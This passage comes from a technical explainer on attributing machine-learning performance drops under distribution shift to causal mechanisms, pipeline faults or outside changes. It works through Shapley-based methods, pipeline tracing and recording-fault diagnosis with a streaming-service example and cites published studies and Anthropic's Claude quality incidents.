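The first bracket is the odds that the row is current, given the variable and its direct causes. The second is the odds given the direct causes alone. Dividing by the second removes any difference between the windows that comes from further upstream. If the variable has no direct causes, the second bracket is the number of current rows divided by the number of reference rows. The method needs at most two classifiers per mechanism. Zhang and colleagues train them on 75% of the data and calculate the amounts on the rest.

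### What the method needs

The engineer needs outcomes from both windows. A streaming service may have to wait a month to learn which subscribers left, and any estimate before then relies on further assumptions. She also needs the correct graph and a record of every variable in it, including common causes such as outages.

Reweighting also requires the reference window to contain every value that occurs in the current data, and new faults often introduce values that it lacks. In the example, the reference window contains no failed joins, so the weight for a failed join would be 0.5/0, which is undefined.

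The engineer can avoid this problem by running the calculation backwards, because Zhang and colleagues prove that swapping the two windows only reverses the sign of each amount. This means weighting the current rows to resemble the reference window. Half of the joins still succeed, so each row with a successful join gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and the others get zero. The weighted Brier score is 0.086, so the join accounts for the whole rise of 0.049. This method wouldn't work if every join failed, because there would be no rows left to weight.

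### A linear example

Zhang and colleagues also work out the amounts for a simple linear model. Suppose the service predicts that next week's listening, Y, will equal this week's, X, so f(x) = x. In the reference window, X has a mean and variance of 1, and Y equals X plus random noise. In the current window, X has a mean of 2, and Y equals 1.5X plus the same noise.

The model's predictions are now too low by 0.5X on average, which adds 0.25X² to the squared error. The average of X² is the variance of X plus the square of its mean, which is 2 under the old listening distribution and 5 under the new one.

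| Mechanisms switched to new | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|
| P(X) only | 0 |
| P(Y \| X) only | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Both | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 |

The Shapley value of P(X) is the average of 0 and 0.75 (1.25 − 0.5), which is 0.375. The Shapley value of P(Y | X) is the average of 0.5 and 1.25, which is 0.875.

The shift in X alone would not increase the error, because the old model was right at every level of listening. The shift still receives a share because the change in P(Y | X) makes the model's error grow with X, and X is now larger. A fixed order that changes X first would assign zero to the shift in X and the full 1.25 to the change in P(Y | X). If listening returned to its old level today, the error would fall by 0.75. Retraining the model to predict 1.5 times X would remove the whole 1.25.

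If the noise has a variance of 1, the terms of the KL divergence are 0.5 for P(X) and 0.625 for P(Y | X), whatever the model predicts. But if the service had been using f(x) = 1.5x all along, the same shift would have reduced the squared error by 0.5, with P(X) contributing +0.375 and P(Y | X) contributing −0.875.

### When the arrow points the other way

The running example assumes that listening affects leaving. But a subscriber who has decided to switch to a rival may stop listening before she cancels, in which case the arrow runs from the decision to listening. Zhang and colleagues use two variables to show why the direction matters.

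Take the model f(x) = x/2. In one version of the world, X causes Y: X has a variance of 1, Y equals X plus noise, and the mean of X rises from 1 to 3. In the other, Y causes X: Y has a variance of 1, X equals Y plus noise, and the mean of Y rises from 1 to 3. Both variables' averages rise from 1 to 3 either way, and the squared error rises by the same amount:

(1 − 1/2)² × (3² − 1²) = 2

If listening (X) causes the decision (Y), the whole change of 2 is attributed to P(X), and the engineer would look for what changed people's listening. If Y causes X, the whole change is attributed to P(Y), and the way listening depends on the decision has not changed. The engineer would then look for what changed people's decisions.

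Zhang and colleagues also simulated a change in P(Y | X) alone. Their method attributed none of the performance drop to P(X) when the arrow in the causal graph was correct, but when the arrow was reversed, it attributed part of the drop to each of the two mechanisms in that graph.

### Tests on faces, patients and tumours

In a test with known answers, Zhang and colleagues generated images of faces from a causal graph, changed between one and six of its mechanisms, and divided the resulting loss of accuracy in a model that predicted gender among the mechanisms. About 90% of the time, the mechanisms assigned the most loss were the ones they had changed, but the figure was only 72% when they had changed two. Some of the changes had little effect on accuracy, so even a correct attribution would assign them little of the loss, which explains part of the shortfall.

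They then studied a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to four in the South. They deliberately left many older patients out of the training data and assumed that only 250 Southern patients were available. The Brier score was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

As a remedy, the researchers added older patients from the Midwest to the training data and retrained the model. This improved performance in the South by 10.8% and narrowed the gap between the regions by 36.6%. It also worked better than retraining on the Southern patients, alone or combined with the original data, because there were so few Southern patients. This is good evidence that the method can point to a useful repair. But the researchers had created much of the age difference themselves, and nobody knows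 how much the other mechanisms, such as how vital signs depend on age, really contributed to the drop.

The amounts attributed to each cause can also be imprecise. In a simulation of the linear case, the typical error in the amount for P(Y | X) was about 0.17 with 5,000 observations, at least as large as the amount itself. With 50,000 observations, the error was about 0.04. An engineer with a few hundred outcomes should repeat the calculation on resampled data before acting on a ranking of the causes.

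For images, the graph can treat the whole picture as one variable. Zhang and colleagues trained a tumour-detection model on tissue images from each of five hospitals, then tested each model on images from the other four. They drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists label what they see. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in P(X), the distribution of images, and little to changes in P(Y | X), the distribution of labels given an image. This fits earlier findings that adapting a model to new images helps on this dataset, but it doesn't show whether the images differed because of the scanners, the staining or the patients.

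In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the images from that of the labels in a harder task, outlining multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. Their data covered 53 patients, four centres and seven annotators. In one experiment they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on the others', and in another they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. The table shows the average loss in Dice score that they attributed to each mechanism. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and the annotator's.

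| Experiment | How annotators draw | How scanners produce images |
|---|---|---|
| New annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| New centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In each row, the larger average belongs to the expected cause, but every spread is larger than its average, so the result for any one annotator or centre could easily point to the wrong cause. The method also attributed part of the drop to the images in the experiment meant to vary only the annotators. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have labelled different sets of cases, and call for tests with known answers.

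The first experiment also shows that measured performance can fall when only the labels change. The model's outlines may be as good as before, but a different person is now judging them. If the streaming service starts to count a missed payment as leaving, its model may score worse even though neither the subscribers nor the features have changed.

### Splitting the drop without a graph

Many teams don't have the causal graph that Zhang and colleagues' method requires. The method in Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky's *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) doesn't need one, because it divides the drop only between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y | X), where X is all of the model's inputs together.

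Because this comparison also needs inputs that occur in both windows, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution that favours them. With p for the reference distribution of X and q for the current one, it is proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A single classifier supplies the weights. If the windows are the same size, each reference row's weight is the predicted probability that it is current, and each current row's weight is the probability that it is from the reference window. The change in loss then has three parts:

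- the old loss on shared inputs minus the old loss on reference inputs, which is large if the current window has more of the cases that were already hard
- the new loss minus the old loss, both on shared inputs, which measures the change in P(Y | X)
- the new loss on current inputs minus the new loss on shared inputs, which is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare before

If 20% of subscribers are inactive in the reference window and 60% in the current one, 36% are inactive in the shared distribution. The model's inputs include only recorded activity, so the method must use X* in place of X.

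| Change in Brier score | Listening falls | Join fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, reference to shared | +0.031 | +0.031 |
| Outcome given inputs | 0 | −0.017 |
| Inputs, shared to current | +0.046 | +0.035 |
| Total | +0.077 | +0.049 |

The split is correct when listening falls, but when the join fails, it attributes more than the whole rise in loss to a shift in the inputs, and the changed relationship seems to have reduced the loss. Loss falls among subscribers recorded as not listening because more of them now stay, and a prediction of 40% is closer to 0 (staying) than to 1 (leaving). An engineer who didn't know the join had failed might look for more data on inactive subscribers, even though most of those recorded as inactive are still listening.

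Cai and colleagues tested the split on shifts they built into census data. After they removed education from the inputs, a model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The split assigned a substantial part of the drop to P(Y | X), which suggests a missing variable. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They also trained a model only on people up to age 25 and applied it to everyone. The drop came mainly from inputs that were rare in training, and training on data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included all ages but had too many young people, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

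### Finding the variables and subgroups behind the drop

The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) requires slightly more causal knowledge. The user separates baseline variables, such as age and sex, from the other features. The method then divides the drop among shifts in the baseline variables, in the other features given the baseline, and in the outcome given both. For the last two, it also scores each feature by how well a change in that feature alone would explain why some groups of people lost more accuracy than others. Bewley and colleagues place the method's causal assumptions between those of Zhang's and Cai's methods.

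Feng and colleagues applied it to a model of hospital readmissions, which was 70% accurate for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure. The average of nearly every feature differed significantly between the two groups, so ordinary drift tests offered little help. The method attributed the drop mainly to the features and gave the highest scores to two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and one to mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals showed there wasn't enough data to say which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

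In another case, a model that predicted public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana. Most of that drop came from a change in P(Y | X), and income was by far the most important feature, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the two states.

Average performance can also hide a large drop in one subgroup. Singh, Xia and colleagues (*Who experiences large model decay and why?*, 2025) test whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of performance. If so, they test whether a change in one or a few features could explain the loss. This second test flags any feature it can't rule out, so a small sample can leave many features flagged.

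Singh and colleagues' most relevant case is another readmission model, which lost 6.1% of its accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. In a subgroup with 42% of the second hospital's patients, accuracy fell by 15.4%. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation both for the shift in the features and for the shift in the outcome given the features. They took this as a sign that the feature's definition had changed, and found that the two hospitals extracted it differently. Once they corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a subgroup with a significant drop due to the shift in the features.

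The failed join produces the same pattern, since it changes both P(X*) and P(Y | X*). The pattern gives a team without a causal graph a good reason to check how the pipeline computes the feature. It doesn't prove that the pipeline is at fault, since listening and the reasons for leaving can both change in the same week.

Singh and colleagues also used their results to decide how to update an insurance model moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. They updated it only for the affected subgroup, using only demographic variables. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, rose from 69.2 to 74.8, compared with 73.0 when they retrained it for everyone. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the targeted update may not be better overall.

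### A fixed procedure for credit models

Banks need a procedure that a regulator can follow. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026) proposes one for explaining drops in the KS statistic, which measures how well a credit score separates people who default from people who repay. The statistic is the largest difference, over all possible cut-offs, between the shares of the two groups that score below the cut-off.

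1. Resample the data to see how much KS varies by chance. Continue only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the fall lies beyond the bank's limit, such as a fall of 20%.
2. Set aside products that exist in only one window, and weight the reference window to match the current mix of products. Stop if the remaining fall is within the limit.
3. Weight the reference window again so that borrowers match the current ones on all of the model's inputs. Stop if this explains enough of the fall.
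4. Treat what remains as deterioration of the model, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it.

In one of Wang's simulations, a risky group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Weighting the reference window to match the new mix of borrowers gave a KS of 20.7%. The change in mix therefore accounted for the fall, and the procedure correctly stopped at the third step. In another simulation, the model's ability to separate borrowers collapsed and KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Weighting gave 75.4%, so the mix of borrowers explained none of the fall and the procedure went on to the fourth step.

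None of the simulations included a recording fault. In the streaming example, the failed join cuts KS from 53% to 26.5%. Weighting the reference window to match the current share of recorded zeros gives a KS of 43.7%, and the drop from there to 26.5% is a further fall of 39%. With a limit of 20%, the procedure would attribute the fall to the model. Wang's suggestions at that point include reviewing the features, which might uncover the failed join, and rebuilding the model, which could train the fault into it.

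### When the model itself has changed

The calculations so far hold the model fixed, but it may also have been retrained between the windows. A new model version is another internal change, and an engineer who has kept the old version can measure the effect by running both versions on the same rows.

For example, a model retrained on the broken activity data predicts a 16.7% risk for inactive subscribers. Once the join works again, its Brier score is 0.097, compared with 0.086 for the old version. The subscribers and the recording of their activity are both back to normal, so the whole difference is due to the new version. If other things have changed too, the analyst can add the model version as another player in the Shapley calculation. She doesn't need to weight the rows for this, because she can run either version on any of them.

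Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to anticipate this kind of harm before a team replaces a model. They consider a new model trained on shifted data and ask how much its loss on the original data could differ from the old model's. Their upper limit is a sum of several terms:

- how much each model's loss on fresh data differs from its loss on its training data
- how far apart the two models' outputs are on the new data
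- how far the inputs have shifted, multiplied by how sensitive the models are to their inputs

Because this is a limit on the size of the change, the terms don't divide up the actual change or show whether the loss will rise or fall, but they can suggest what to check. In one experiment, Anjidani and colleagues adapted a model trained on photographs to paintings, choosing which paintings to label to bring the two sets of images closer together. As they labelled more, the measured distance between the sets fell from 0.18 to 0.10, which would have looked like an improvement to an engineer monitoring only the inputs. But the gap between the old and new models' outputs more than doubled, and the change in loss on photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48.

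They also combined the terms for model change and input shift into a score for deciding whether to release a new model. Across 20 candidate models adapted from photographs to sketches, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual harm, and a single threshold separated all the harmful updates from the harmless ones. A much simpler measure, the model's confidence in its top answer, did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.87 in absolute value and an AUC of 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation.

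TRACE assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, but a failed join changes P(Y | X) for the recorded features. When both model versions and a labelled sample from before the fault are available, comparing the models on that sample is simpler and measures the harm directly.

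## Tracing an alert to a component or an outside cause

An alert often reaches someone who can't repair its cause. Paleyes and colleagues describe a fictional online coffee shop where Nadia, the developer on call for the ordering service, gets an alert about slow responses. She finds that the service feeding hers has also slowed down and calls a colleague, who finds that the service one level further up is slow too. The cause is a memory shortage in the warehouse's storage service, three levels up from the ordering service, so the alert should have gone to someone else.

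### Searching backward from the output

Paleyes and colleagues propose to automate what Nadia did. Their search runs on the graph of a dataflow program and starts from the output that has shifted:

1. Put the output stream in a queue.
2. Take a stream from the queue and find the step that produces it.
3. Measure how far that step's mechanism has changed between the windows.
4. Score how much each of the step's input streams contributed to the shift in the final output, and add those streams to the queue.
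5. Repeat until the queue is empty.

The search visits every stream that feeds the output and no others. Two paths can lead to the same stream, so the program should keep a list of the streams it has visited. The search takes longer than the halving search for a single fault, which skips most of the pipeline, but it can find several faults at once.

The engineer gets a measure of change for each step and a score for each stream. She needs both because a step can change a lot without affecting the output, for example if it only reformats subscribers' names. The stream with the highest score points to the step that produces it. If that stream comes from outside the program, the input data have shifted.

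The scores can be Shapley values or a simpler ratio, a stream's KL divergence between the windows divided by the output's. In the earlier chain from recorded activity to flag to discount, the divergences after the join failed were 0.38, 0.27 and 0.20, so the ratios are 1.9 for recorded activity and 1.4 for flags. An unchanged step can't increase the divergence, so in a chain with one fault the ratio never falls going upstream from the output to the faulty step, and above that step it is zero. Two faults that partly cancel would break this pattern. Paleyes and colleagues used Shapley values in their experiments and didn't test the ratio.

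### A bug and a data shift in an insurance program

The experiments used a program that processes car insurance claims. It separates low-value claims from high-value ones, classifies the low-value claims as simple or complex, and calculates a payout. In one experiment, Paleyes and colleagues broke the classification step so that it labelled every low-value claim simple. In the other, they left the program alone and raised the claimed amounts by 50%. These are the scores from one run of each:

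| Stream | Every low-value claim labelled simple | Claimed amounts up 50% |
|---|---|---|
| New claims | 0.0011 | 0.1995 |
| Claim values | 0.0033 | −0.0043 |
| Low-value claims | 0.0012 | −0.0151 |
| High-value claims | 0.0009 | 0.0613 |
| Simple claims | 0.0140 | 0.0083 |
| Complex claims | −0.0087 | 0.0066 |
| Payouts | 0.0004 | 0.0078 |

With the bug, the simple claims get the highest score, and the complex claims get the next largest in magnitude. Both come from the broken step, so the two largest scores correctly locate the fault.

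When the claims are larger, the method correctly gives the new claims the highest score. But it gives the high-value claims almost a third as much, although the step that produces them worked as before. The fitted mechanisms probably had to extrapolate to amounts that were rare in the old data. An engineer might spend an hour checking the threshold for high-value claims before looking at the claims themselves. Paleyes and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times on random inputs and report that the method's choice of source was statistically significant.

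### Why the published probabilities are not confidence

Paleyes and colleagues also give each stream a "probability", such as 47% for the simple claims and 66% for the new claims, and suggest that engineers use it to judge the method's confidence. Each probability is the absolute value of the stream's score in the table divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores, so the simple claims get 0.0140 / 0.0296 = 47%.

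The calculation doesn't ensure that 47% is a calibrated probability, meaning that the method would be right in about 47 of every 100 cases where it gave that figure. Suppose nothing has changed and three streams get scores of 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0001 from noise alone. Their "probabilities" are 50%, 25% and 25%, the same as if the scores were a thousand times larger. The figures also depend on how the graph is drawn. The broken classification step accounts for about three quarters of the total, but that share is split between its two output streams.

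The attribution scores are better read as shares of the total change. Repeating the calculation on resampled rows shows how stable a ranking is, but an incorrect graph can put the same stream first every time.

### Five demonstrations in working software

Paleyes and Lawrence applied the search to programs in three existing dataflow systems:

| System | Program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Seldon Core | insurance claims | every low-value claim labelled simple |
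| Seldon Core | insurance claims | claimed amounts up 50% |
| Node-RED | earthquake dashboard | a delay of 0.5 to 1 second in the step that builds charts |
| SciPipe | analysis of two DNA segments | a different number of lines read from one segment |
| SciPipe | analysis of two DNA segments | a different number of lines read from the other segment |

In all five experiments, the right node had the highest average score over 20 runs. For the earthquake dashboard, whose data stayed the same, the search used the number of messages that passed through each step in five seconds. The search can therefore trace a slowdown as well as a change in values.

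These tests were small, with at most 20 nodes in each graph and a single change that the researchers introduced in each experiment. The results are averages over 20 runs, but an engineer investigating an incident has only one. A node with a clearly higher average than the others can still fail to rank first in a fair number of single runs, and Paleyes and Lawrence don't report how often that happened. They don't consider the technique ready for production yet.

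They also leave for later the case, common in machine learning, in which whole datasets move through the graph instead of single records. In the streaming service's pipeline, for example, each row of the play log is a song and each row of the feature table is a subscriber, so an engineer has to convert a step's inputs and outputs to one row per subscriber before she can compare them.

### Three questions, one view at a time

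The backward search stops at the program's boundary. Leest and colleagues propose a procedure that also looks for causes outside it and specifies when each team should hand over to another. The procedure uses their layered map, which has a system view, subsystem views and an environment view. The engineer scores the variables in one view, then chooses the next view based on where the scores are concentrated.

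| Question and what to score | Where the score concentrates | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subsystem? Score the final output of each. | An output computed from other outputs, such as the decision to contact a subscriber | That subsystem changed, and what feeds it did not | Open its view |
| | The features, which have no causes in this view | The data pipeline changed, or the world did | Open the data pipeline's view |
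| Which component? Score the steps and modulators of that subsystem. | A modulator, such as parsing quality | The procedure has found the cause | Stop and repair it |
| | An intermediate output, but no modulator | The step changed for a reason that nobody recorded | Inspect the step's code and job history by hand |
| | The first variable in the data pipeline | A fault at the intake, or a real change | Go on to the environment view |
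| Does an outside cause explain it? Score the real-world variables. | A cause of the shifted quantity, such as service quality | An external change explains the shift | Wait if it is temporary, consider retraining if it lasts |
| | The shifted quantity itself, such as listening | Cannot determine | Look for an unrecorded fault or a missing outside cause |
| Any of the three | Several variables at once | Noise, or several causes | Investigate them in parallel |

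The procedure works with any method that scores mechanisms, and Leest and colleagues illustrate it with Shapley values. Scoring one view at a time saves computation. Three views of six variables each have 192 combinations of mechanisms to evaluate in total, compared with 262,144 for a single map of 18 variables.

The drawback is that misreading the system view sends everyone to the wrong team. If the engineer reads each of three views correctly 90% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she gets all three right only 73% of the time. Leest and colleagues don't say how much of the score has to fall on one variable before it counts as concentrated. Pairs of normal weeks could help set that threshold too.

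### One alert followed to two causes

Leest and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an alert on a model that ranks promotional offers. Suppose the streaming service has such a model, which relies heavily on whether a subscriber played anything the day before. Normally, 20% of subscribers played nothing the day before. The model ranks a free month first for 90% of them and for 10% of everyone else, so the free month comes first for 26% of all subscribers. One morning that figure is 42%, and the team that runs the model gets an alert.

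The engineer starts with the system view. Among subscribers with the same recorded activity, risk scores and rankings have not changed. But 40% of subscribers now have no recorded plays, which gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%. The engineer therefore attributes the whole rise of 16 percentage points to the activity feature, and the alert goes to the data engineers.

In one version of the story, the cause is a parsing error. A new release of the phone app writes play events in a format that the parser can't read, and a quarter of subscribers have installed it. A quarter of the 80% who listened therefore appear to have played nothing, which adds 20 percentage points to the share with no plays. The data pipeline's view includes a modulator for parsing quality, and the score concentrates there. After accounting for how many events the parser could read, the daily counts depend on the log as before.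 The procedure stops here, and the data engineers can correct the parser and rerun it on the stored events. They still have to trace the error to the app release themselves, unless the map has a variable for it.

In the other version, an outage stops a quarter of subscribers from playing anything all day. The feature and the rankings shift by exactly the same amounts as in the first version. Parsing quality and the age of the tables are normal, so the score goes to the daily play counts, the first variable in the view. The data engineers pass the case to the environment view, which has an arrow from outages to listening. The affected subscribers played nothing, as in an earlier outage, while the others listened as usual, so the score moves to the outage.

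If the reference data contained no earlier outage, the engineer could check only that nothing had changed for everybody else.

Retraining makes no sense because the outage is over, but that morning's rankings may still be poor. The model learned what to offer people who chose not to listen, and people who couldn't listen because of the outage may not need a free month to stay. The service could reasonably hold back the offers for a day.

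### When nobody monitors the faulty step

If the pipeline doesn't record parsing quality, the engineer can't tell the parsing error from the outage until she reaches the environment view, because the score falls on the daily play counts in both cases. By then she has ruled out only the internal causes that somebody recorded, though Leest and colleagues describe internal causes as ruled out at this point. In their later work on model testing, they write more carefully that inferring a change in the population requires comparable recording in both windows, and that what one can infer depends on which parts of the pipeline are instrumented.

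So the fault does get passed on, but the procedure doesn't have to label it an external change. If there was no outage and no other known cause changed, the score stays assigned to listening itself, and the procedure correctly returns "cannot determine".

A coincidence is more likely to mislead. Suppose a small outage affected 5% of subscribers on the same day as the parsing error. Someone who checks only the incident calendar will blame the outage and stop investigating. But an outage of that size would raise the share with no plays only from 20% to 24%, and the recorded share is 40%. Most of the score therefore stays on listening, and the investigation continues. Avoiding the mistake requires an estimate of how strongly outages affect listening, which an arrow on a diagram doesn't provide.

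Even that estimate fails in two situations. First, the fault and the outside cause may affect the same people. If a regional network failure stops people listening for an hour and then loses the rest of the day's events, everyone in the region has zero recorded plays, just as in a full-day outage, and the estimate assigns the outage the whole score. Second, the outside variable may come from the same damaged data. If a service measures its quality by counting completed songs in the play log, the parsing error would lower both that count and recorded listening, and poor service would seem to explain the entire drop. Outside variables should come from a separate source, such as the servers' own monitoring.

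Monitoring gaps are common at the intake. Leest and colleagues ran seven focus groups, and only two of them systematically tracked the quality of source tables. In four of the groups, participants said that gaps in monitoring kept them from working out what an alert meant. One wanted checks "at each interface, before going to the next". Another discovered that an upstream feature was arriving empty, and the only sign was a drop in the number of predictions. For the streaming service, the most useful addition would be the app's own count of events, which the pipeline could compare with the number it received.

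More monitoring also causes more false alarms. One team reduced them by acting only when several signals changed together, such as a feature's share of missing values and the distribution of predictions.

### What has been tested since

Leest and colleagues propose the three questions but report no experiments. Their research agenda starts with tests on simulated systems, with different levels of monitoring and more or less complete maps, followed by case studies in production. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published evaluation or reported use of the procedure. A version of the paper appeared at a conference on AI engineering that year. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) include it among the 44 studies they review in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, but still list causal diagnosis of drift as a task for future research. The later experiments by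 Leest and colleagues don't test the procedure either, because they treat the whole population as one mechanism.

The closest evidence comes from *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents trace faults back through a data pipeline's lineage. When GPT-4o mini was wrong, it usually followed the right path but stopped too early. Of its wrong answers, 60% lay between the cause and the symptom, and its answers were on average about one step short of the cause. GPT-5 mini named no cause in 60% of cases. When it named one, it was exactly right 88% of the time, so it identified the exact cause in about 35% of all cases.

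Faults that silently changed values were harder to trace than outright failures. GPT-5 found the cause of 78% of silent faults and 83% of failures, while GPT-4o mini traced none of the silent faults. The GPT-5 models collected nearly all the relevant evidence in the silent cases, but without a failing test to start from, agents could not confirm a single cause and often ran out of steps. A distribution shift is usually a silent fault. Current models are much stronger than these and may do better. Checking a component's inputs before blaming it is a simple precaution against the most common mistake, which people can make too.

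Naveed and colleagues recommend that researchers inject faults deliberately, including several at once in different layers, and report how often the true cause ranks first or near the top, how long the diagnosis takes and how much manual work remains. A proper test of the three questions would do this and also report the share of internal faults that the procedure attributes to an external cause, since that is its most harmful error.

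### Three bugs behind one set of complaints

Real incidents can be harder to trace than the examples so far. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models complained that the answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked like normal variation at first but came from three separate bugs.

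The incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), gives the dates of two of them. One degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. By September 9, the company had fixed both but was still investigating reports about Claude Opus 4.1. On September 12, it announced that it had identified the causes of all the reported problems.

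The August 5 bug was a routing error. A load-balancing change on August 29 increased the traffic the bug affected, according to snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, an online summary of the company's account. InfoQ reports that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. Another summary, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that later requests tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Some users could therefore have trouble all day while others had none.

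The company had few ways to see this pattern. In *Anthropic*, the developer Simon Willison quotes two of the company's reasons for the delay: its evaluations missed the degradation, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A label for the type of server that handled each request would have helped most. Suppose 5% of answers are bad on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones. If 1% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.15%, which nobody would notice. If 16% do, it rises to 7.4%, which could still be mistaken for normal variation. Comparing the two types of server would show a rate of 20% against 5% from the first day. On a system map, the type of server would be a modulator, and the procedure would stop there. If users' ratings included the label, the engineers could make this comparison without reading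 anyone's conversations.

### Changes that hid one another

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar investigation from spring 2026 in more detail. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the model had become less capable, and the company eventually traced the complaints to three changes. The last column of the table is an inference about what would have separated the affected requests from the rest.

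| Change | In effect | Who was affected | Useful record for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | users who kept the default | effort setting |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | sessions that had been idle for over an hour | idle time and amount of reasoning kept |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | users of the new prompt | prompt version |

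Anthropic writes that each change affected different users at different times, so the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. An investigation that looked only for bugs would have missed the cut in reasoning effort, which the company had made deliberately and announced in the product.

Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the bug that deleted the model's reasoning. It had passed code reviews and automated tests, and it occurred only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One concerned message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the tool displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tried to reproduce the complaints were often using a version in which the bug didn't appear. A record of the experiments active in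 each session would have shown them that their own sessions were a poor comparison.

The same bug also kept the system from reusing stored work from earlier requests, because it deleted the reasoning. The company believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Failures to reuse stored work are easy to count, unlike a decline in answer quality, and a chart of them, split by whether a session had been idle, might have shown a jump on March 26. But to connect the two sets of complaints, someone would have needed a causal graph in which both led back to the same step.

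The engineers didn't need a statistical model to find the effect of the instruction on length. They removed lines from the prompt, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found a 3% drop on one of them. Attribution methods simulate switching one mechanism at a time, and the engineers did this on the real system. The order of switching matters here too, because the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

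Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public version of the tool, and that it will gradually roll out any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. A gradual rollout lets engineers compare users of the old and new versions in the same week.

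## Telling a recording fault from a real change

A shift that first appears where data enter the pipeline is the hardest to explain, because the engineer has no earlier recorded variable to compare it with. Either the recording went wrong or people's behavior changed.

### When the shape of the data helps

Suppose that subscribers listen for an average of 20 minutes a day in the reference window, and that 5% don't listen at all. In the current window, the recorded average is 14 minutes. Here are three possible explanations:

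| | Reference window | Join fails for a random 30% | Everyone listens 30% less | A random 30% stop listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded average (minutes) | 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Recorded at zero | 5% | 33.5% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Recorded average of the rest (minutes) | 21.1 | 21.1 | 14.7 | 21.1 |
| Truly not listening | 5% | 5% | 5% | 33.5% |

A histogram separates a uniform fall from a failed join, although a monitor that tracks only the average would miss the difference. No histogram can separate the failed join from a random 30% of people stopping. In both cases the recorded distribution is

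Q(X*) = 0.7 · P(X) + 0.3 · (everyone at zero)

where P(X) is the distribution of listening in the reference window. Every statistic of this feature is therefore the same, and more subscribers won't help. Mixtures fit too. If the join fails for 20% of subscribers and an unrelated 12.5% stop listening, 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of the old values remain, and the recorded data are the same again.

Real changes are rarely this random. Light listeners probably stop listening more easily than heavy ones, which would raise the average of the rest above 21.1. A failed join usually has nothing to do with how much someone listens, so an unchanged average among the rest is a sign of a fault. It is only a mild sign, because an outage is a real change that also stops light and heavy listeners alike.

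### Following a change to its effects

To separate the two causes, an engineer needs a second variable. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, work out which second variables help. In their model, every variable has a true value, which depends on its direct causes and some noise, and a recorded value, which normally equals the true one. Two kinds of anomaly can occur:

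- A measurement anomaly replaces the recorded value X* and leaves the true value X alone.
- A mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value X, and the record correctly shows the new value.

(Their paper uses the star for the true value instead.) The causal arrows connect the variables' true values, so a mechanistic anomaly in a variable spreads to its effects, but a measurement anomaly doesn't.

For example, people save songs to playlists while they listen. Suppose that subscribers save a song on 40% of the days they listen and 2% of the days they don't, and that saves go to a table the failed join doesn't affect. If a subscriber's record shows no listening but a saved song, that save is 20 times as likely if she did listen as if she didn't. A day without a saved song is much weaker evidence that she didn't listen, because it is only about 1.6 times as likely if she didn't (98%) as if she did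 (60%).

If the graph contains no variable that listening affects, either anomaly changes only one recorded number. Suhr and colleagues show that the two are then indistinguishable, even with unlimited data, if their replacement values have the same distribution. One can estimate only how often one or the other happened. The uniform fall was easy to separate from the failed join without a second variable because their replacement values have different distributions.

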